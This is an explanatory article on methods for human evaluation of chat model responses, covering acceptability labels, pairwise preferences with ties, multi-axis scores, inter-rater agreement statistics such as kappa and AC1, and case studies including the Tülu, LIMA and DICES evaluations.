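# Designing human evaluations of chat model responses: acceptability labels, pairwise preference with ties, and separate quality scores

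## Three ways to judge a response, and how agreement between raters is measured

Human evaluation of chat models means asking people to read and judge a model's responses. Developers use the judgements to choose between two models, check whether a round of training helped, and find out where a model still fails. Language models now do much of this judging. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 research papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Of the papers from 2025, 46% used an LLM judge (a language model in place of a human rater), 43% used human raters, and only 16% checked the LLM judge against people. Without such a check, nobody knows how reliable an LLM judge's verdicts are, so human judgement remains the standard for evaluating this cheaper method.

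Human judgement depends on the question asked. An evaluator can ask a rater whether a response is acceptable, which of two responses is better, or how good a response is on each of several qualities.

### One prompt, two responses

*HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation framework from Stanford, discusses a prompt that asks how to get rid of the smell in gym shoes. Response A suggests, in two sentences, washing the shoes with a mild detergent and letting them air dry, or using a shoe deodoriser. Response B lists seven steps, including baking soda, a night in the freezer and alternating between two pairs, and explains each in a few sentences.

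A rater who gives an acceptability label looks at one response on its own and marks it accept or reject. Some designs add an unsure label. The acceptance rate is the share of a model's responses that raters accept, and it measures how often the model meets the standard set in the instructions. Most people would probably accept both responses to the shoe prompt, so their labels would not distinguish A from B.

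For a pairwise preference, the rater sees both responses and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the design allows it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rater could pick B for its detail or A for its brevity. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, which means little unless the reader knows how ties are counted. Suppose a model wins 45 comparisons out of 100, loses 25 and ties 30. Its win rate is 45% if a tie counts as no win, 60% if a tie counts as half a win, and 64% if the evaluator drops the ties.

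A win rate shows which model people prefer, but not whether either model is good. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which at the time had a rating of 1162 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' responses. The rating put GPT-4 above its rivals, but a reader could not tell from it whether the model made things up 1% of the time or 50%.

Scores on separate axes give more detail. Each axis is one quality that the rater scores by itself, often from 1 to 5. The five axes in *HELM Instruct* are helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. If the axes are relevance, usefulness and factuality, a rater might give A scores of 5, 3 and 5, because it is on topic and true but lacks detail. B might get 5, 5 and 4. It loses a point on factuality because it recommends the freezer as a way to kill the bacteria behind the smell, and freezing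 leaves many bacteria alive. A developer can average the scores on each axis over many responses to see where a model is weak.

A single study can use more than one format. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), on health chatbots, had raters judge each response on its own, answering yes, somewhat or no on four dimensions, and then compare responses from three models in pairs. It reported the ratings as mean scores and the comparisons as win rates, with a fixed rule for ties. Raters had guidelines and examples for every rating option, but no guidance on what makes a response good when comparing two, so they chose winners by their own priorities.

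### What the three axes mean

Relevance is whether the response addresses the request, usefulness is whether it helps this user, and factuality is whether its claims are true. A response can do well on one and badly on another. For example, an accurate history of the running shoe would do well on factuality but would not help this user.

Raters also need different things to judge each axis. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how researchers ran a human evaluation, distinguishes quality that a rater can see in the output alone from quality relative to the input. Judging relevance requires little more than the prompt, because relevance is relative to the input. Judging factuality requires knowledge from outside the conversation, which the rater may already have or may need to search for. Judging usefulness usually requires the rater to imagine the user.

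The same form distinguishes correctness, where someone can state in general when an output is as correct as it can be, from goodness, where people can only decide which of two outputs is better. Factuality is a matter of correctness, at least for claims that someone can check, and usefulness is a matter of goodness. Nobody can describe the most useful possible answer about gym shoes, so a 5 for usefulness is less precisely defined than a 5 for factuality, and two careful raters can more easily disagree about it.

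Researchers do not use these names consistently, so two studies that both report a relevance score may have measured different things. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) describes relevance as the importance of the content, which suits summaries better than chat. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) found that half of the criteria labeled "coherence" were actually relevance, consistency or keeping to the context.

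### Raw agreement and kappa

For any of these formats, an evaluator wants to know whether a second rater would give the same judgement. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. If two raters accept the same 85 of 100 responses, reject the same 5, and disagree on the other 10, their raw agreement is 90%.

Some of that agreement would arise even if neither rater had read the responses. Each of them accepts 90 responses out of 100, and two people who accept at that rate at random will both accept 81% of the time and both reject 1% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

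kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two raters above, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. The same formula works for pairwise preferences, with the first response, the second response and a tie as the three labels. Some studies instead use tie-discounted accuracy, which gives partial credit when only one of two raters calls a tie.

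*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports raw agreement and kappa for five kinds of judgement by the same two raters, and the two measures differ greatly. The benchmark tests whether an assistant applies a remembered preference in the right situations. For example, a user who likes mouth-numbing food asks what to order, in one situation when eating alone and in another when sharing the bowl with someone who got hiccups from the table sauce. Both situations in a pair have the same request and the same four candidate replies, which GPT-5.5 wrote. The two raters independently checked 200 of these pairs.

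| What the raters judged | Judgements | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply in this situation? | 400 | 99.25% | about 50% | 0.985 |
| Is the pair a properly controlled comparison? | 200 | 99.50% | 99.50% | 0.000 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | 97.77% | −0.010 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | 100% | undefined |
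| Is this candidate reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.72% | about 55% | 0.728 |

On the question of control, one rater accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They disagreed only once, but kappa is exactly 0. Kappa's numerator is raw agreement minus the agreement expected by chance. Because the first rater accepted everything, the two agree whenever the second accepts, which is 99.5% of the time. Chance agreement is 100% times 99.5%, plus 0% times 0.5%, which is also 99.5%. Kappa would still be 0 if the second rater had accepted only 100 pairs, because raw and chance agreement would both drop to 50%. When one rater uses a single label, kappa is 0 regardless of how the other labels the pairs, unless both use the same single label. In that case, which occurred on the question of whether the preference was still valid, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

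For the acceptability of the candidate replies, raw agreement is lower but kappa is much higher. The four replies to each request included one that answered an unrelated task and others that followed or set aside the preference, so both raters rejected many replies and chance agreement was only about 55%. The raters agreed on 87.7% of individual replies, well above chance. Lu and colleagues found that the two raters chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62.0% of situations, because disagreeing on any one of the four replies made the sets different.

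### Why kappa falls when nearly everything is acceptable

Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates, because raters would then often agree by chance. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, calculate this chance agreement for two raters who accept at the same rate. It is 50% when each accepts half the items, 58% when each accepts 70%, and 82% when each accepts 90%. As chance agreement rises, each disagreement lowers kappa more. With raw agreement fixed at 90%, kappa is 0.80 if the raters accept half the responses, 0.44 if they accept 90%, and −0.05 if they accept 95%.

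If a team repeats an acceptability study with a stronger model and gets the same raw agreement from the same raters, it should expect a lower kappa, because more of the responses will be acceptable and the agreement expected by chance will be higher. The lower kappa would not mean that the raters had become careless.

Several studies encountered this effect, though none specifically evaluated chat responses. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses a language-model pipeline to find reports of AI harms on social media. Two raters judged most of the sampled items correct, and kappa was 0.000 wherever one of them judged every item correct. *RupeeBias* (2026) did not report kappa because its raters found nearly all of a set of Hinglish translations acceptable.

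The same problem affects scores on separate axes. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, the two raters gave almost every item a 4 or a 5, which made kappa uninformative. On one axis, both gave a 5 every time. When the same raters counted citation reasons, the numbers varied widely, and kappa was 0.91 or 0.85 depending on the weighting. An axis on which every model scores near the top is also little help in comparing models, which may be why researchers drop such axes. Yang and colleagues found that human evaluations of dialogue systems now score fluency and informativeness far less often, and they think this is probably because models have improved.

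Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In PairPref, the low value seems to reflect real disagreement rather than just an artefact of the statistic. When judging whether requests were natural and answerable, one rater objected to three situations and the other to six, with none in common. Their 97.75% agreement came entirely from situations that neither objected to. If the purpose of an evaluation is to find a good model's rare failures, those nine objections are the only evidence, and a kappa of about zero fairly describes the raters' agreement on them.

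### What alpha and AC1 add

Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters on every item. Large evaluations seldom meet this condition, because many raters each see part of the data and some skip items. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing ratings. It compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it can weight disagreements by size, so that a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, deleted half the ratings from simulated data sets and found that alpha stayed within 1% of its true value, while Fleiss' kappa, another coefficient for several raters, was off by more than 20%. The problem of the dominant label also affects alpha, because its chance term depends on how often raters use each label.

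Gwet's AC1 is an attempt at a cure. It has the same form as kappa with a different chance term, 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' acceptance rates. This term can never exceed one half, and it shrinks as acceptance rises. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 for every case. Their three raters sorted 57 clinical trials by whether the trial had randomised individuals or communities, and nearly all had randomised individuals. All three raters agreed on 84.2% of the trials. Kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. (AC1 can exceed 84.2% here because it counts agreement between pairs of raters, so a trial on which two of the three agree still earns something.)

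Vach and Gerke argue that AC1 gives high scores to agreement it should discount. Suppose two raters each accept 90 of 100 responses and never reject the same one. They agree on 80, the lowest number possible at those acceptance rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76, which many readers would take for solid agreement. The criticism also applies to PairPref, where AC1 is about 0.98 for the nine objections that never overlapped.

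The objection seems right for evaluations of strong models, where a high AC1 follows almost automatically from a high acceptance rate. It is also a reason not to apply kappa's verbal grades to other coefficients. *RupeeBias* replaced kappa with a version that depends only on raw agreement and the number of labels, then called the result "almost perfect" on a scale that Landis and Koch designed for kappa. It is safer to report raw agreement and each rater's acceptance rate beside any coefficient, so that readers can work out how much agreement to expect by chance. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement figure.

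### Reliability and validity

All of these coefficients measure reliability, which is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it or the raters change. Validity is whether a score measures the quality it is named after. An evaluation can be reliable without being valid. For example, two raters who both give response B full marks for factuality agree perfectly, but both have missed the doubtful claim about the freezer. Adding more raters of the same kind would raise confidence in the score without making it more accurate. Caban points out that when researchers test agents on simulated users who misrepresent real ones, raters who agree about an agent's performance are agreeing about a distorted picture of it.

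Scores can also mislead when a criterion has the wrong name. If the instructions define "coherence" as staying on topic, raters may apply that definition faithfully and reach a high kappa, but the published coherence score will actually measure relevance.

Some items have no single right answer, so low agreement does not prove that a measurement has failed. One rater may want a seven-step answer and another a two-sentence answer, though both have read the item correctly. A coefficient that treats every disagreement as error cannot distinguish a careless rater from one with different needs.

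## Asking for acceptability and preference together: the Tülu study of 2023

Asking the same raters for both acceptability labels and pairwise preferences makes it possible to check whether the two favour the same model. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, and two of their models ranked in opposite orders on the two measures.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, on different collections of prompts and responses to see which collection made the best assistant. One mixture held only human-authored data. Another added responses from OpenAI's GPT models, and they named the models trained on it Tülu. The human evaluation covered four models: ChatGPT, Tülu models with 65 billion and 7 billion parameters (Tülu 65B and Tülu 7B), and a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on the human-authored mixture (the human-data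 model).

### What the raters did

The 18 raters were researchers at the Allen Institute for AI or students at the University of Washington. They worked from 332 instructions, 252 from one existing test set and 80 from another. For each instruction, a website showed the rater the outputs of two models, in random order and without the models' names. The rater answered three questions: is output A acceptable, is output B acceptable, and which is more helpful? Raters could use Google or any other tool.

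The instructions defined a response as acceptable if it answered the request, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. None of these conditions requires depth, so a short correct answer passes as easily as a long one. A rejection also does not show which condition the response failed.

The comparison had five options. Either response could be "clearly" or "slightly" better, or the rater could call a tie. A tie could mean the responses were equally good or equally bad, but the acceptability labels show whether the rater had accepted or rejected them. Some other designs get this information by offering "both good" and "both bad" as separate options.

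Raters were supposed to label the acceptability of each response in isolation, but they saw both responses while labelling. A mediocre response may look worse beside an excellent one. Tülu 65B was in every comparison, so Tülu 7B and the human-data model were at least compared with the same model.

### Two orders for the same models

*Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025), a dissertation by the study's first author, gives exact percentages. Raters accepted 90.1% of ChatGPT's responses, 79.8% of Tülu 65B's, 72.3% of the human-data model's and 68.7% of Tülu 7B's. The preferences were as follows.

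| Tülu 65B against | Tülu 65B clearly better | Tülu 65B slightly better | Tie | Rival slightly better | Rival clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.2% | 20.5% | 33.1% | 19.3% | 19.9% |
| Tülu 7B | 24.1% | 21.1% | 31.9% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| Human-data model | 26.8% | 23.2% | 29.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |

Tülu 65B lost to Tülu 7B in 22.8% of comparisons and to the human-data model in 20.1%. Tülu 7B still does better than the human-data model if ties count as half a win (39% to 35%) or are dropped (34% to 29%). But the human-data model's acceptability rate was 3.6 percentage points higher than Tülu 7B's. Wang and colleagues read this as evidence that pairwise comparison can miss a model's deficiencies, since the human-data model was more likely to give an acceptable response, if not a high-quality one.

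The evidence for this reversal is weak. No rater compared Tülu 7B with the human-data model, so their preference order is inferred from how each did against Tülu 65B. If their odds against Tülu 65B predict how they would do against each other, Tülu 7B would win about 56% of the direct comparisons that had a winner. That prediction may not hold, because the two Tülu models learned from the same data and probably write in a similar style. Raters comparing them may have judged mostly on accuracy, whereas the human-data model also differed from Tülu 65B in style.

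The gaps are also small, at 12 acceptances and 9 wins out of 332 responses. Treating the two models' results as independent samples gives the acceptance gap of 3.6 points a standard error (the typical amount by which a figure would vary from one sample of prompts to the next) of about 3.5 points. With ties counted as half a win, the preference gap is 3.8 points and its standard error is about 3.1. Either gap could easily be due to chance. A paired test would be more precise because both models answered the same prompts. Stanford AIMS's *Tulu Human Evaluation*, an entry in a database of evaluation results, has the acceptability label for each item, so that test could be run for acceptability.

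Other results in the dissertation make the reversal more believable. The human-data model beat Tülu 7B on all five automatic benchmarks that Wang reports, which cover knowledge, reasoning, multilingual question answering and coding. On grade-school maths it scored 60.0% against 25.0%. But when GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, Tülu 7B had the higher win rate, 48.6% to 43.4%. The benchmarks rank the two models in the same order as the acceptability labels, while GPT-4's judgments rank them in the same order as the human preferences. The GPT-4 comparison is indirect too, and GPT-4 has its own biases.

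### How a model can win more often and be accepted less

The reversal can occur even when raters are careful. Suppose two models, P and Q, each answer 100 prompts. P writes detailed responses but makes more mistakes than Q, which is brief and usually correct.

| Number of prompts | P's response | Q's response | Raters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Acceptable, detailed | Acceptable, brief | P |
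| 30 | Significant error | Acceptable, brief | Q |
| 10 | Significant error | Significant error | Tie |

Raters accept 60% of P's responses and 90% of Q's. Yet P wins 60 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 10, which is a win rate of 65% if a tie counts as half a win. A developer who looked only at preferences would choose P and get four times as many unacceptable responses as with Q.

The acceptance gap depends only on prompts where raters accept one response and reject the other. In the example there are 30 of these, and all favour Q. The preference result also depends on prompts where both responses get the same label, and P's 60 wins all come from those. As long as raters always prefer an acceptable response to an unacceptable one,

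wins − losses = acceptance gap + (wins − losses on prompts where both responses have the same label)

For P, that is 60 − 30 = −30 + 60.

The same arithmetic gives a rough breakdown of the Tülu results, rough because Tülu 65B has a single published acceptance rate for all three match-ups and because raters may sometimes have preferred a response they had rejected. Against ChatGPT, Tülu 65B's losses exceeded its wins by 11.5 points, and the acceptance gap accounts for 10.3 of them. Against the human-data model, its wins exceeded its losses by 29.9 points, and the acceptance gap accounts for only 7.5. So ChatGPT's lead seems to have come mostly from having fewer responses rejected, while Tülu 65B's lead over the human-data model came mostly from comparisons in which raters had given both responses the same label.

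This contrast gives better evidence than the reversal does that the two questions measure different things. The acceptance gaps were similar, but the preference gaps differed by about 18 points, roughly three times the standard error.

Length is one possible explanation. About four-fifths of the examples in the human-authored mixture come from two collections with short responses. The Tülu mixture adds ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations whose average response is roughly seven times as long as in one of those collections and eleven times as long as in the other. The human-data model probably learned to answer briefly, which would lower its acceptability only a little and its helpfulness more. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences among their 13-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different words and word pieces in the responses,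 but people may care less about length than GPT-4 does.

The preferences may still have been right, because a detailed response with an occasional mistake may be the better choice for someone who wants a first draft and will check it. The acceptance rate should matter more to someone who will act on the answer without checking it, such as a person asking about a drug dose.

Preference and acceptability results can differ more when models are good. If raters accept 95% of the responses from each of two models, both responses are acceptable on at least 90% of prompts, so nearly all preference judgments compare two acceptable responses. Raters already accepted 90.1% of ChatGPT's responses in 2023, and Stanford AIMS lists the Tülu labels as saturated. An evaluator who reused these instructions with a current model would need either harder prompts or a stricter definition of acceptable. Wang's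 dissertation reprints the 2023 ratings and conclusion and does not repeat the experiment with newer models.

### LIMA and a grade above acceptable

A second study from 2023 combined preferences with a three-level version of the acceptability question. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. To test the model, also called LIMA, they had crowd workers compare its responses to 300 prompts with those of five other models. The workers said which response was better, or that neither was significantly better.

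LIMA's response was equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) and 65% with DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. These figures are generous to LIMA because they count every tie as a success. Bard's response was better 42% of the time, but if ties counted as successes for Bard too, the two models' scores would add up to more than 100%.

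These comparisons do not measure how often LIMA failed, so Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of its responses themselves. They graded each response "excellent", "pass" if it met the requirements of the prompt, or "fail" if it did not. Six failed, 19 passed and 25 were excellent. In the Tülu study's terms, that is an acceptance rate of 88%, although a sample of 50 is compatible with a true failure rate from about 6% to 24%.

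The "excellent" grade records some of what an accept-or-reject label leaves out. If the human-data model's responses were acceptable but plain, as Wang and colleagues suggest, this scale would have shown many passes and few "excellent" grades, which might have explained the preference result without any comparison. But Zhou and colleagues did not report grades for the five rival models, so we can't tell from their main evaluation whether grades and preferences would have ranked the models the same way.

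The LIMA paper used both formats in a small test of conversation. It compared a version of LIMA fine-tuned without any dialogues to one with 30 dialogues in its fine-tuning data. Over ten conversations with each, the version without dialogues failed on 15 of 42 turns and the version with them on 1 of 46. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. In comparisons of whole conversations, the version with dialogues was significantly better in seven and tied in three, so the choice of format hardly matters when one model is this much better.

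### Tie-discounted accuracy

Both studies had to measure how far raters agreed about preferences when one of the answers was a tie. Raw agreement treats "A is better" against "tie" as just as bad as "A is better" against "B is better". Zhou and colleagues used tie-discounted accuracy instead, which scores each pair of judgements as follows:

- 1 point if both raters give the same answer, including two ties
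- half a point if exactly one of them says tie
- 0 points if they pick opposite winners

The final score is the average over all items. On 50 shared comparisons, pairs of crowd workers scored 82%, mixed pairs of a crowd worker and an author 81%, and pairs of authors 78%. With so few items, these differences are well within sampling error.

The half points raise the score two raters would get by chance. Suppose both raters answer independently and at random, each choosing a tie with probability t, A with probability (1 − t)/2, and B with probability (1 − t)/2.

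The probability of the same answer is the probability of two ties plus that of two As or two Bs:

t² + 2 × ((1 − t)/2)² = t² + (1 − t)²/2

The probability that exactly one rater says tie is 2t(1 − t). At half a point each, these cases add t(1 − t) to the average. The chance level is the sum:

t² + (1 − t)²/2 + t(1 − t) = (1 + t²)/2

Chance agreement is 0.50 if raters never call a tie, 0.56 if they tie on a third of the items, and 0.625 if they tie on half. Raw agreement over the three answers would have a chance level of only 0.33 for raters who tied on a third of the items.

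The formula assumes that raters choose A and B equally often. If they don't, the chance level becomes (1 + t² + d²)/2, where d is the difference between the shares of A and B. Even the 22-point lean towards Tülu 65B over Tülu 7B would add only about 0.025.

Tie-discounted accuracy is a poor way to screen for inattentive raters, because a rater who calls every item a tie does better than chance. If the other rater calls a tie on a third of the items, the first gets a full point for each of those and half a point for each of the rest, which averages 0.67.

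### What agreement of 0.84 and 0.72 means

Wang and colleagues had two raters judge the same items in a subsample of their data. They report a subsample of 119, but the 63 comparisons with ChatGPT and 59 with Tülu 7B that they list add up to 122. The raters' agreement was 0.84 on acceptability and 0.72 on preference. For preference, the researchers merged "clearly better" with "slightly better" and measured agreement with tie-discounted accuracy.

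The two agreement figures come from different scoring rules with different chance levels, so they don't by themselves show that people agree more about whether a response is acceptable than about which of two is better. Raters called a tie in about a third of comparisons, so chance agreement on preference is about 0.56. For acceptability, chance agreement would be 0.625 if raters accepted 75% of the responses. The published acceptance rates, weighted by how often each model appears in the subsample, average about 80%, which puts chance agreement at 0.68.

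Applying kappa's correction for chance to both figures gives:

| | Reported agreement | Chance level | Share of the possible improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability, 80% accepted | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Acceptability, 75% accepted | 0.84 | 0.625 | 0.57 |
| Preference, one-third ties | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

Agreement on acceptability is still higher, at 0.50 against 0.37, but with about 120 comparisons, each of these shares has a standard error of about 0.07 to 0.09. The difference is not much larger than that, so the study does not establish which question raters answer more consistently. Wang and colleagues warn that, with this much noise, earlier human evaluations that used few examples may be unreliable.

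A tie-discounted score of 0.72 can also result from very different patterns of disagreement. Two raters might give the same answer on 72% of the items and pick opposite winners on the other 28%, where they contradict each other about quality. Or they might give the same answer on 44% of the items, while on the other 56% one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. In that case they never contradict each other about quality, and differ only in how large a difference has to be before they name a winner. A table showing how often each pair of answers occurred would distinguish the two cases.

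## The unsure label: the DICES safety ratings and later studies

Raters in the Tülu study had to accept or reject each response, even when they could not tell whether it was acceptable. An unsure label lets a rater decline to choose, but the evaluator must then work out what the label means and how to count it. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-documented case, a public collection of chatbot safety ratings called DICES.

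### How the DICES raters used unsure

The conversations in DICES come from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters read each conversation, which had at most five turns, and judged the chatbot's last reply. In one part of the dataset, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged a share of 990 conversations. In the other part, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 raters and 36,400 ratings.

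A rating in this smaller part consisted of answers to 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. Raters answered no (safe), yes (unsafe) or unsure to each. Aroyo and colleagues then combined the 16 answers into one overall label:

- unsafe if the rater answered yes to any question
- unsure if there was no yes but at least one unsure
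- safe if every answer was no

Just over 60% of the ratings came out as safe, 33% as unsafe and 6% as unsure.

The 6% is the share of ratings with at least one unsure and no yes, not how often raters chose unsure on individual questions. It omits raters who were unsure on one question and said yes to another, and it counts a rater who was unsure once in 16 questions the same as one who was unsure on all of them. Among the ratings without a yes, about 9% contained an unsure, so the rate per question in those ratings could be anywhere from 0.6% to 9%. The 6% is therefore a poor guide to how many unsure labels to expect in a study with a single acceptability question.

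It is also unclear who chose unsure. Aroyo and colleagues chart the overall labels by gender and by racial or ethnic group, but they do not discuss which groups were unsure more often. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts of the collection and found, for example, that South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a reply safe. But their model puts safe, unsure and unsafe on one scale, so the result doesn't show whether these women were more likely to choose unsure or more likely to choose unsafe.

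Raters can disagree widely without many of them choosing "unsure". In one conversation that Homan and colleagues describe, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Black raters called it unsafe almost twice as often as White raters did (70% against 36%). The share of unsure labels, 8%, was close to the average for the whole set, even though the raters were deeply divided.

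Such splits were common. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) reports a round of ratings on the 990 conversations, with about 40 raters for each. About a quarter of the conversations had nearly as many votes for safe as for unsafe. Nineteen of the raters had also taken part in a round four months earlier. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times, so a rater who avoids the unsure label may still give a different answer on another day.

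The chatbot in these conversations dates from 2022 or earlier. Later work has mostly reused the ratings rather than collecting new ones. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate people's answers, keeps unsure as an answer option for the DICES questions. Its sample question is whether the reply seems unsafe overall for any reason. The overall label in DICES came from the rule above, though, so raters might have chosen unsure more or less often if asked that question directly.

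### Four reasons to be unsure

Response B in the gym-shoe example gives mistaken advice about the freezer. Suppose a rater marks it as unsure, and the instructions, like those in the Tülu study, rule out significant errors.

The rater may not know whether freezing kills bacteria. The remedy then is to let the rater look it up or to send the response to someone who knows, because another rater with the same gap would also be guessing. Even a very large number of raters does not replace expertise. In DICES, safety experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe although most raters had called them safe.

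Or the rater may know that the claim is false but consider the response borderline, since six of its seven steps are sound. Looking things up won't help here, but adding raters will, because the share who accept the response shows how close it is to the line. A finer scale would also record that the response is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Meta's researchers offered an unsure label for borderline cases like this in 2024, when they tested the safety of Chameleon, a model that handles text and images.

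A third possibility is that the rater cannot tell what "significant" means. Additional raters would then apply their own definitions, and the acceptance rate would partly reflect how many raters used each one. The evaluator needs to rewrite the instruction, with examples of what does and does not count as significant, and have raters redo the affected items.

Finally, the rater may be tired and want to move on. This calls for shorter sessions or better pay, and for attention checks. Fatigue is a risk in a study like DICES, where the median time per conversation was two minutes. At that pace, a rater would need nearly 12 hours to get through 350 conversations and 5,600 safety questions. The data include a time for each response, so a researcher could check whether unsure labels became more common late in the work or when raters were rushing. A tired rater can also answer no to every question,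 which counts as a safe rating under the DICES rule.

The label alone doesn't show which reason applied, but a follow-up question can. *Middle alternatives revisited*, a study of 3,113 people in Britain in 2008, used this method on survey answers such as "neither agree nor disagree" to questions about the European Commission, nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Respondents who chose the middle answer then said whether they had an opinion "right in the middle" or no real opinion. The study concluded that the middle answer is a way of saying "I don't know". A rating website could ask a similar question after every unsure label, offering the four reasons above. This would add little work, since unsure labels are usually a small share of all labels, but some raters will be reluctant to admit they were saving effort.

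### What survey research suggests about offering it

Survey researchers have long argued about whether to offer a "don't know" option. It frees people who have no opinion from the pressure to make one up, but it also encourages satisficing, which means settling for an easy answer instead of thinking the question through.

Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, studied nine experiments in three household surveys. The "no opinion" option appealed most to people with less education and people who put little effort into their answers. People also chose it more often late in a survey and when they answered in private rather than aloud. Leaving it out did not reduce the quality of the answers, which the researchers judged by how consistent the answers were over time and how they changed when the question changed. Many survey organisations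 have since stopped offering "don't know" on questions of opinion.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, argue that this advice overlooks people who guess. If people with no opinion must choose between two answers, they may pick at random, and enough random answers will pull the result towards 50–50. To test this, they asked 4,810 Americans about eight policies in an online survey and offered "don't know" to a randomly chosen group. People who knew less about politics were more likely to use it. Among those who gave an opinion, people who had been offered "don't know" were more confident in their answers than people who had not, as one would expect if the least certain had chosen it. Offering the option changed the balance of opinion on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points.

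An error of that size would hardly matter in most opinion polls, but it can matter when comparing two similar models. Tülu 7B and the human-data model were only 3.6 points apart in acceptability. Rating a response can also be more like a knowledge test than an opinion question, for example when the rater has to decide whether a drug dose is correct. Forcing an answer from someone who doesn't know it adds noise to the acceptance rate, and nobody can remove it afterwards because the guesses look like any other label.

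But raters often work through hundreds of items, and Krosnick and colleagues found that people used the option more as a survey went on. A third option may also make labels less consistent. *Middle alternatives revisited* cites research by Duane Alwin in which three-point scales were significantly less reliable than two-point scales. Alwin attributed this to the ambiguity of the middle option. The case for an unsure label is therefore strongest when raters are likely to lack knowledge that the evaluator can supply later. It is weaker for questions of taste, which a rater can usually answer by thinking a little longer.

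### How the counting rule can change the winner

Suppose raters label 100 responses from each of two models. They accept 70 of model A's responses, reject 18 and are unsure about 12. For model B they accept 74, reject 24 and are unsure about 2.

| How the evaluator counts unsure | Model A | Model B | Higher acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As not accepted | 70% | 74% | B |
| As half an acceptance | 76% | 75% | A |
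| Left out | 79.5% | 75.5% | A |
| As accepted | 82% | 76% | A |

The top and bottom rows show that A's acceptance rate is between 70% and 82% and B's is between 74% and 76%, depending on how many of the unsure responses are acceptable. B's range falls inside A's, so these labels do not show which model has more acceptable responses. If the same share of unsure responses is acceptable for both models, A is ahead when that share is above 40% and B when it is below.

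These bounds are separate from sampling error. With 100 responses per model, the difference between two acceptance rates near 70% has a standard error of about 6 points, so none of the gaps in the table would be convincing even without the unsure labels. Collecting 10,000 responses per model would reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points, but A's range would still be 12 points wide if raters were unsure about 12% of its responses.

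Counting "unsure" as "not accepted" makes sense when a response must be clearly acceptable before anyone uses it, as with medical advice. But it penalises a model when raters don't know enough to judge, because a correct but technical answer counts as not accepted if none of them can confirm it.

Leaving out unsure labels treats them as missing data. For model A, this assumes that raters would have accepted the 12 unsure responses at the same rate as the other 88, which is 79.5%. That assumption might be fair if raters were unsure because the website had a fault or they ran out of time. It is too generous if they hesitated because something in the response looked wrong. Leaving out unsure labels also favors models whose responses are hard to check, since an error that leaves raters unsure doesn't count against the model.

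Treating unsure as a middle grade usually means scoring accept as 1, unsure as 0.5 and reject as 0. This gives the same result as forcing every unsure rater to guess and having half of them guess accept. For DICES, Homan and colleagues coded safe as 0, unsure as 1 and unsafe as 2, but their statistical model used only the order of the labels and estimated the distances between them from the data. Even the order is doubtful when a rater is unsure for lack of knowledge. For example, a rater who chooses unsure because they have never heard of a slur is not judging the reply to be halfway between safe and unsafe.

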